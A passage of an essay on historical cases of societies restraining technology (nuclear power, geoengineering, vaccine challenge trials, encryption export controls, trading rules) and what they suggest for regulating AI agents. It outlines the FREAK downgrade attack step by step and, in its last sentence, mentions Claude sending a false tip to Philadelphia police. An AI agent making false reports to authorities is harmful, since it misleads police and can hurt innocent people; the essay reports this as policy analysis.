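The Three Mile Island accident made things worse for an industry that was already in trouble. Devanney points out in *The anti nukes scuppered nuclear* that American utilities ordered only a handful of reactors after 1975 and none after 1978. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

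The explosion of a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl in 1986 had a wider effect. In preliminary work, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) report that growth in the number of plants fell sharply afterwards, especially in democracies. They also report that in the United States, campaign donations from fossil fuel groups rose, and politicians who received them became more likely to vote against nuclear power. Some of the restraint therefore came from competitors who stood to profit from it. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) concludes from the same research that Chernobyl ended American construction. Long construction times help reconcile this with Devanney's dates. Plants ordered in the early 1970s were still opening in the 1980s, so the fleet kept growing for years after the orders stopped.

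Evidence from Sweden makes it more likely that the Chernobyl accident itself changed people's minds about nuclear power. Rain and wind spread the fallout unevenly over the country. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, found that voters in municipalities with more fallout were more likely to choose the Green Party, after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power. Opposition to nuclear power grew mainly among people who followed local media closely. But Sweden gets over 40% of its electricity from reactors, according to AI Impacts, so a memorable accident doesn't necessarily make a country abandon a technology.

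Holding back new plants can also increase the danger from existing ones. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that delays to new reactors in democracies kept older, less safe ones in use for longer.

### France and Italy

France reacted to the 1973 oil crisis by building reactors on a huge scale. The government announced the programme, known as the Messmer Plan, without public or parliamentary debate, and protests slowed it much less than similar protests slowed programmes elsewhere. Reactors now supply about 70% of French electricity.

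According to Liu and colleagues, France's costs at least doubled as it moved to larger and more complicated designs. The true rise may be larger, since Koomey and colleagues say the official figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs. France's latest reactor cost more than $10,000 per kilowatt, according to a correction Liu and colleagues published using a 2025 review by French state auditors. Costs therefore rose even where the government was determined to build, though much less than in the United States.

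Italy held a referendum on nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. Between 70% and 80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and began planning new reactors. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

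Nuclear power supplied most of one country's electricity and none of its neighbour's. In the United States, protesters couldn't win a national ban, but companies stopped ordering reactors because they cost too much. AI Impacts isn't sure whether opponents intended regulation to have that effect, or whether the regulator just had no reason to care if anyone built a plant.

### Fewer reactors, less learning

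AI Impacts argues that restraint reinforced itself. With fewer plants to build, engineers had fewer chances to try improvements, so costs stayed high and companies ordered even fewer plants. If the learning rate is 20%, meaning that costs fall 20% each time capacity doubles, a country that doubles its capacity four times pays 41% of the original cost (0.8 to the power of 4). A country that stops after two doublings pays 64%, which is 56% more for the next reactor, even if its engineers lose none of their expertise.

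The American nuclear industry lost expertise during the long gap in construction. Suppliers stopped making parts that met nuclear standards, and experienced workers retired or moved on. The Institute for Progress partly blames delays at Vogtle, a plant in Georgia, on a contractor that wasn't ready for the difficulty of nuclear work.

But a lack of practice can't have started the increase. American costs began rising in the late 1960s, when companies were building reactors faster than ever. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that each of the four most widely built American designs became more expensive as builders repeated it. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Practice seems to help only if the rules and designs stay the same long enough for builders to use what they've learned.

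South Korea and China fit this explanation. A single South Korean company designs, builds and runs the country's reactors, and its reported costs fell steadily, though nobody has independently audited them. In China, costs halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly flat. Liu and colleagues credit stable rules, state financing and an effort to make parts domestically, some of which cost half as much as imports. A typical Chinese reactor takes five or six years to build.

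### The revival of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 many governments had changed their minds about nuclear power. The United States aimed to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050, and more than 30 countries had pledged to triple the world's capacity by mid-century. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were investing in nuclear power for their data centres.

American restraint on nuclear power lasted for decades. Of the US reactors started after 1978, only the two new units at Vogtle have been completed, and work on those began 35 years later, in 2013. The revival will take many more years. The Vogtle units cost more than $15,000 per kilowatt, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*.

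According to the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), AI companies hoped to get 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra nuclear power by 2028, but a large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop.

The reversal suggests that restraint weakens when somebody in particular stands to gain. Cleaner air benefits millions of people a little, but no company can charge them for it. A firm that needs electricity for its data centres can buy a reactor's whole output and lobby for permission to build it. But this is a guess about motives, since governments also wanted to cut carbon emissions. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that governments are using an AI race with China to justify abandoning older safety standards.

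Restraint in some countries never stopped others from going ahead. CSIS's *China's Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that China aims to have 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030, more than the 102.5 gigawatts the United States had in 2025.

### Geoengineering and human challenge trials

AI Impacts has studied two other cases in detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the value forgone in each case only to the nearest power of ten or so:

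| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Voters, governments and regulators |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards |

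Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts thinks it might cost only $1–10 billion a year. Researchers treated the subject as taboo for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold. Small advocacy groups have still stopped outdoor experiments, partly by arguing that nobody has shown the method to be safe, though that is hard to show without experiments.

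The trillions of dollars in benefits would come around the middle of the century, when warming will do more damage. AI Impacts isn't surprised that nobody has used the method yet, because it would work within months or years, so there is little reason to start early. The case is better evidence that scientists can hold back research than that anyone has given up trillions of dollars.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Researchers need permission from institutional review boards, the ethics committees that American law established in 1974. Opponents of the trials still cite the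 Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated. The restraint was only partial, since researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018.

The boards' incentives help to explain their caution. A board will be blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but will probably hear nothing if it refuses a trial that would have saved thousands. Suppose a trial would do as much good if it succeeded as harm if it failed, but the board gets ten times as much blame for harm as credit for success. The public would gain on average from any trial with less than a 1 in 2 chance of harm, but the board would approve only those with less than a 1 in 11 chance.

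### Maas's longer list

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas on the legal site Verfassungsblog, lists many more candidates, including both long delays and outright abandonment. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of an internet. In England, investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

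Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the ones that were never built, and some decisions to hold back left no public record. When a government drops a promising technology, later observers tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

His own list shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. He suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because drivers saw petrol engines as more masculine. But batteries then also stored far less energy for their weight than petrol, so a driver who didn't care about appearances might still have chosen a petrol car. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of both cost and fear of accidents, and only the fear counts as restraint.

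### Testing the cases

Nuclear power in the United States has the same problem. AI Impacts calculates that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to cheaper, better-regulated nuclear power would save $16 billion a year in direct costs and about 20,000 lives. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would save almost nothing in direct costs and about 2,000 lives, so a utility with access to cheap gas had little financial incentive to build them.

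Politics helped to determine the costs, so the outcome wasn't purely commercial. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that in American states with more environmentalist politics, nuclear plants cost more to build but coal plants did not. This is only a correlation, but if local opposition caused the difference, society resisted the technology by making it unprofitable for companies. Liability works in much the same way in the game between the two travel sites.

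Closing a working reactor is clearer evidence of restraint, because the owner has already paid for construction. Italy did this after 1987 and Germany after 2011. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors cost $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit from avoiding accidents and waste was about $0.2 billion a year. Politicians may have gained votes by closing the plants, though, so the people who made the decision may have given up less than the government as a whole.

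A technology may greatly benefit society without strongly tempting any one actor to develop it. Pfizer couldn't have collected most of the value of ending the pandemic a month sooner, and no company can charge the world for a cooler climate. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance is uncertainty about how much of the benefit any one actor could have captured. It says the real temptation across these cases could have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

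The way researchers found the cases limits what anyone can infer from them. AI Impacts brainstormed, asked people for suggestions and then picked promising examples. Finding 50 technologies that people held back would mean a restraint rate of 50% if there were 100 tempting technologies, but 5% if there were 1,000. Neither AI Impacts nor Maas has counted the tempting technologies that people went ahead with. A fairer test would start from a list of inventions that experts considered promising in, say, 1960, and follow every one.

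Even a selected list of examples can disprove a universal claim. If technological determinism means that no society can refuse a useful technology for long, Italy's closed reactors are a serious counterexample. But they provide very little evidence about whether the next attempt at restraint will succeed.

### What carries over to AI agents

A memorable accident could turn people against agents, as accidents did against reactors. Lawmakers responded to the Hugging Face attack with new bills, but the attack injured nobody and most people could ignore it. People might react indiscriminately to a worse incident. AI Impacts observes that Chernobyl was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, yet much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them. A disaster caused by a laboratory's test agents could discredit an airline's harmless booking assistant.

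Norms are likely to help less than they did with geoengineering, where a small group of scientists could make a subject disreputable. A great many people have already built careers on AI, and OpenClaw's users don't need a journal editor's approval. Norms against breaking the rules may be more useful. An executive who ignored nuclear safety regulations would lose their career, and AI Impacts thinks the world would be much safer if people felt the same way about AI developers who ignored safety rules. That requires rules clear enough for everyone to recognise a breach.

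No American regulator has to approve an ordinary agent before its release, so nobody in government yet has the incentive to refuse that review boards have. Bank security managers do, because they may lose their jobs if they let in an agent that empties accounts, whereas blocking a useful one only annoys a few customers. Their caution could keep agents out of bank accounts long after the agents became safe enough.

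The physical differences between agents and reactors matter more. A nuclear site can employ 5,000 construction workers, and its neighbours can see it for years before it opens. Opponents have time to organise, sue and change the rules while the owner's money is tied up in construction. Someone can connect an agent in an afternoon on a home laptop, and a developer who dislikes a new rule can rewrite the software in a week. A commenter in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a discussion on LessWrong, adds that it is harder to win support for strict regulation of AI because a company can train and sell a system within a year and may recover its money a few years later.

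Training the largest models looks more like building a reactor, because it requires expensive data centres, but AI Impacts points out that an observer may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. Maas adds that restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop with no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, and when the public was averse to it. He finds these features weak or missing in AI.

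Nuclear risk also grows roughly with the number of plants, so a country that builds half as many reactors avoids about half the risk. Harm from agents' mistaken purchases grows with the number of agents in the same way, but AI Impacts fears that a single system could cause a global disaster. Even if one country restrained agents as successfully as Italy restrained nuclear power, everyone would still be exposed to such a system built by its neighbours.

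## Encryption and automated trading

Encryption software and automated trading resemble AI agents more closely than reactors and vaccine trials do, because both consist of software that acts over networks and that anyone can copy in seconds. The American government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but eventually gave up. It let people own any trading program they liked and regulated the orders those programs sent to stock exchanges.

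### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values (2^40), and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

In the early 1990s American law classed most encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study for Congress, identified two purposes. Officials wanted to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, which stops intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. They also wanted to see and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to more and more messages in the long run, so the policy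 should be judged by how much time it gained.

The controls had exceptions. Products made only for banking could use encryption of any strength, and products that only checked a user's identity faced lighter rules. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. The council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

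The limit soon looked much too low. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took eight days to break a 40-bit message by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The message was an order form for the browser company Netscape's online shop, with an invented name and address. A few months later an American student did the same with one $83,000 graphics computer, which would have needed about 15 days to try every key. The same computer would take around 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

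### PGP and the Clipper chip

The American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Users put it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. The government opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann for publishing encryption software online, but closed it in 1996 without charging him. *NRC crypto breifing* (Decius, 1996), a mailing-list post, quotes someone at a talk that November who was angry that he had not been prosecuted and complained that PGP was as strong as military encryption, "and it's out there!" Convicting Zimmermann would not have removed the copies already in circulation, and punishing OpenClaw's developers would not remove existing copies of OpenClaw.

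In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but leave copies of its keys with government agencies. This arrangement, known as key escrow, would let officials listen in if they had legal authority. Manufacturers didn't have to use the chip, and few customers wanted it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze also showed how to use its encryption while defeating the escrow.

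The administration tried key escrow again in 1995, when it offered to relax export rules for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held copies of the keys. Tech Monitor reported that the National Research Council's committee opposed any immediate, aggressive promotion of key escrow. The Clipper chip and the 1995 offer both allowed encryption on a condition, but the condition gave customers nothing they wanted, and foreign buyers had little reason to accept it when PGP was free.

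### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish an academic paper and two computer programs describing it. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the paper or the programs, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. Under the rules that followed in 1996, posting such a program online counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions to keep it from going abroad.

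Bernstein sued in 1995, and the trial judge, Marilyn Patel, held that source code (a program in the form people write and read) was speech under the First Amendment. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that the licensing system was unconstitutional. Officials could refuse a licence on very broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the refusal. If they referred an application to the president, there was no deadline for an answer.

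The judges also noticed that the rules generally exempted source code printed on paper but covered the same code on a disk. Philip Karn, an engineer, had already shown how odd this was in 1994, when officials let him export a textbook containing complete encryption programs but then required a licence for a diskette with the same programs on it.

Bernstein's victory over the controls didn't last, though people often credit him with defeating them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its decision later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel ruled that he had no standing to challenge them.

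A similar dispute could arise if the government required a license to publish open-weight models. The scaffolding around an agent is ordinary source code, so Bernstein's argument might cover it. The argument would be harder to apply to a model's parameters, because the 1999 decision relied on the fact that people read source code to understand ideas, and nobody reads billions of parameters that way.

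### How much the export controls delayed

Critics of the controls pointed to the many other sources of encryption. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones, and judged the foreign products about as good as the American ones. The limits became a greater burden as commerce moved online. The exception for banks dated from when banks were the main customers for encryption, but by the mid-1990s any shop that took card numbers over the internet needed it too.

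Even so, the National Research Council concluded that the export controls had slowed the worldwide use of encryption somewhat. Over half of information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary programs. The council guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software. Everyone else used whatever came with their browser or word processor, and the controls kept strong encryption out of the versions that American companies sold abroad.

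The export controls probably slowed the adoption of strong encryption, though they couldn't stop someone who was determined to use it. It is hard to tell how much they slowed it, because few Americans used encryption even though they could buy it freely, so some foreigners would have gone without it anyway. The controls were least useful against the major powers, which mattered most to the intelligence agencies but wrote their own encryption.

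This delay hurt American companies and their customers. One firm removed every encryption feature from a product, even the features for checking users' identities that it could have exported under the lighter rules. An American multinational couldn't easily encrypt files at an office in China because a Chinese company owned the site, and intruders broke in and copied the files.

The council recommended letting companies export 56-bit encryption easily and raising the limit as computers improved. In 2000 the government relaxed the rules for mass-market and open-source software. The controls had lasted about nine years after the release of PGP, a substantial delay given that their supporters knew they would eventually fail.

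### FREAK and Logjam

The controls caused more trouble 15 years after the government relaxed them. When a browser opens a secure web page, the browser and the server first agree on a method of encryption. To comply with the export rules, engineers in the 1990s had included deliberately weak methods in the standard for these connections, limiting the keys used to set them up to 512 bits. (These keys work differently from the 40-bit kind, so 512 bits is weak.) The engineers dropped the weak methods from the next version of the standard, and the main browsers stopped offering them, but many servers still accepted them to support old software.

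In 2015 researchers discovered that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using the weak keys. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe how the attack, called FREAK, works:

1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection, and an attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wifi, intercepts the request.
2. The attacker asks the website for a weak export key instead.
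3. The website supplies the key with its genuine signature, and the attacker passes it on.
4. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the key even though it never asked for a weak one.
5. The attacker, who has worked out the matching private key, can now impersonate the website.

The fourth step worked on Safari, Chrome, Internet Explorer and several other browsers. Breaking a key took hours, but many servers reused the same key for days, so an attacker could break it in advance. More than a quarter of secure web servers still supported the weak method. Owners could fix this by changing a setting, and many quickly did. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* shows that the vulnerable share of servers with browser-trusted certificates soon fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. Among the million most popular domains, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%.

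The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the standard itself, so it didn't need a programming error in the browser. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 8.4% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. The weak method relied on a large prime number, and 92% of those sites used one of two primes. After a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Because the sites shared a weakness, as copies of one AI model do, an attacker could reuse the same work against many of them.

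Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, blames the export rules for weakening the standard so badly that they harmed people with up-to-date software. Site owners and browser programmers are also to blame, because they had 15 years to remove the old methods. But a weakness that a government puts into a shared standard is hard to remove. If a future standard for agents let officials stop any agent with a remote command, criminals would try to learn the command, and old agents might keep obeying it long after the law had changed.

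### Trading by algorithm

A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares may use a trading program to split the sale into thousands of small orders, because a single huge order would push the price down. High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second for a tiny profit each time. Their share of American stock trading seems to have grown from roughly a fifth in 2005 to half or more by 2010, though estimates depend on the definition of high-frequency trading.

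The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, said in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* that automated trading brings faster execution and some lower costs. It also warned that the speed of these systems can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the crash to one large sale. A trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which rise and fall with the S&P 500 share index. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) values the sale at $4.1 billion.

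The trader gave the job to an algorithm. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished within 20 minutes. Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when high-frequency programs pass contracts among themselves without wanting to keep them. Suppose traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. If high-frequency programs buy those 9,000 and pass them among themselves five times, they add 45,000 contracts to the volume. With other trading unchanged, the algorithm would then sell 13,050 in the following minute, though demand hadn't grown.

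*SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the official lessons, which include a warning that high volume does not necessarily mean a market can absorb large orders. The lessons attribute much of the crash to how the selling program and other firms' algorithms reacted to one another. Not everyone accepts that one sale explains the crash. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market that day, and American authorities said his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

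The futures exchange's computers helped to end the fall by automatically pausing trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The E-Mini's price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Individual shares had no such protection, and some briefly traded for a penny. Within weeks, regulators began introducing five-minute trading halts for any large company's shares if their price moved too far too fast.

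### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

Investors and trading firms reach an exchange through a broker, a licensed firm with access to it. Before 2010 some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checks, a practice called naked access. In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, which made brokers responsible for every order they sent, whether for customers or for themselves.

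Under the rule, a broker's systems must block two kinds of order before they reach an exchange. The first is an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance. If a customer with a $1 million limit has already used $900,000, the systems should block an order for another $200,000. The second is an order that looks like a mistake because its price or size is unreasonable or it repeats earlier orders. The broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Most of the rule took effect in July 2011 and the rest that November.

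### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares in 2011 and 2012. On 1 August 2012, more than a year after the rule first applied, the firm lost over $460 million because it made a mistake installing software.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function afterwards. In 2012 they wrote a new function that was switched on by the setting once used for Power Peg. They meant to delete the old code, but a technician missed one of eight servers.

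When the market opened, the setting activated Power Peg on that server. With no working counter, it kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

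Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without looking for similar ones elsewhere.

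A working limit would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At a steady rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in under a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same proportion of its positions as it actually did, it would have lost about $7 million.

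The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million in its first enforcement of the market access rule. That was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost the company. Knight paid for most of the damage itself, but it had underestimated the danger and didn't require a second technician to check the installation. Liability therefore doesn't always make a company careful, even when it will bear nearly all of the loss. This strengthens the case for specific safety rules.

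### Whether the limits worked

Knight didn't have the order checks that the rule required, so its loss isn't evidence that such checks are useless. The loss does show that a major firm can fail to obey a rule a year after it takes effect. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls were adequate, mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked as intended. They never asked what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight's chief executive then certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice that this fell short of certifying that it complied.

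Trading halts have a mixed record. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide rules stopped American share trading for 15 minutes on four days. Trading resumed each time without a collapse like the one in 2010, though nobody knows how those days would have gone without the halts. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted individual shares and funds more than a thousand times, mostly in the first hour. Some funds were trading far below the value of the shares they held, and the halts may have kept away buyers who would have closed the gap.

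The rules don't seem to have slowed the spread of automated trading much. High-frequency firms still accounted for around half of American share trading several years later. Their share fell somewhat from its peak, but market volatility, which these firms depend on for much of their profit, also fell, so it's hard to know whether the rules contributed.

The rule may have met little resistance because it applied to every broker at once. Checking an order takes time, and a few millionths of a second matter to the fastest traders. If only one broker had introduced checks, it could have lost those customers to rivals that still offered naked access. Once every broker had to check orders, customers couldn't avoid the checks by switching. A rule that bound both travel sites in the earlier game would have solved the same problem for them.

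### Controlling copies and controlling access

| | Encryption export controls | Market access rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the government controlled | Copies of programs leaving the country | Orders entering an exchange |
| Who had to comply | Anyone who sold or published encryption | Brokers |
| How people could avoid it | Download a copy or use a foreign product | Trade somewhere else |
| Effect on use | Slower for several years, then widespread | Widespread, with limits on orders |

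A copy of PGP worked as well in Paris as in Boston and needed nobody's permission, but a trading program is useless without an exchange, which is valuable because so many other people trade there. The programmer can keep the code secret, change it every day or run it abroad, but the program's orders to buy American shares still have to go through a broker that could lose its licence. Similarly, banks can refuse payments from agents without controlling anyone's copy of OpenClaw.

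The comparison exaggerates the difference in two ways. First, the SEC had an easier job. It wanted automated traders to behave safely and didn't try to reduce their number, while export officials tried to keep a useful product from people who wanted it. The market access rule is therefore good evidence that a government can set conditions at a gateway, but weak evidence that it could use one to hold back adoption. Second, the export controls did have some effect, mainly because a few American companies supplied most of the world's software and so were a kind of gateway between encryption and ordinary users. Large developers and app stores could be a similar gateway for agents, though only for people who don't look for them elsewhere.

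### Where agents differ from trading programs

The open web has no equivalent of the broker, so an agent can reach millions of websites directly, and each owner has to decide separately whether to let it in. A village library can't afford to check its visitors as carefully as a bank can. An exchange can identify the broker that sent each order and cut that broker off, but a website's owner often can't tell an agent from a human customer, let alone identify the company behind the agent.

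Harmful orders are also easier to define than harmful web visits. Every order has a price and a size, which a broker can check against set limits. An email or a complaint form has no comparable figures, and a harmful one may look exactly like a harmless one. Checks for repetition would transfer better to web activity. A simple counter could stop an agent that booked the same hotel room 40 times in a minute, whatever the agent was trying to do.

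Exchanges can also undo some mistakes. After the 2010 crash they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the worst of the fall, but let trades just under that threshold stand. The cancellations protected people who had sold good shares for almost nothing, but took profits from those who had bought them. After Knight's error the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, so Knight bore most of its losses. Nobody can reverse an agent's leak of private data, so any check has to happen before the agent sends the data.

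Gatekeepers also make mistakes. The SEC relied on brokers such as Knight to catch other people's errors, but Knight's own software caused the damage. Similarly, a bank that blocks outside agents may still run its own agent with access to a million accounts. The SEC's rule covers a broker's own trading as well as its customers', and a rule for banks would need to cover their own agents as well as outside ones.

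Something like the market access rule would probably work best for agents' payments. The law could require every bank and card company to check an agent's payments against a limit and look for duplicates before any money moved. This would cover home-built agents as well as Meta's, provided the bank applied the limit to the account and didn't rely on recognising the agent. It would not have stopped Claude from sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which involved no payment and went through a form open to anyone.
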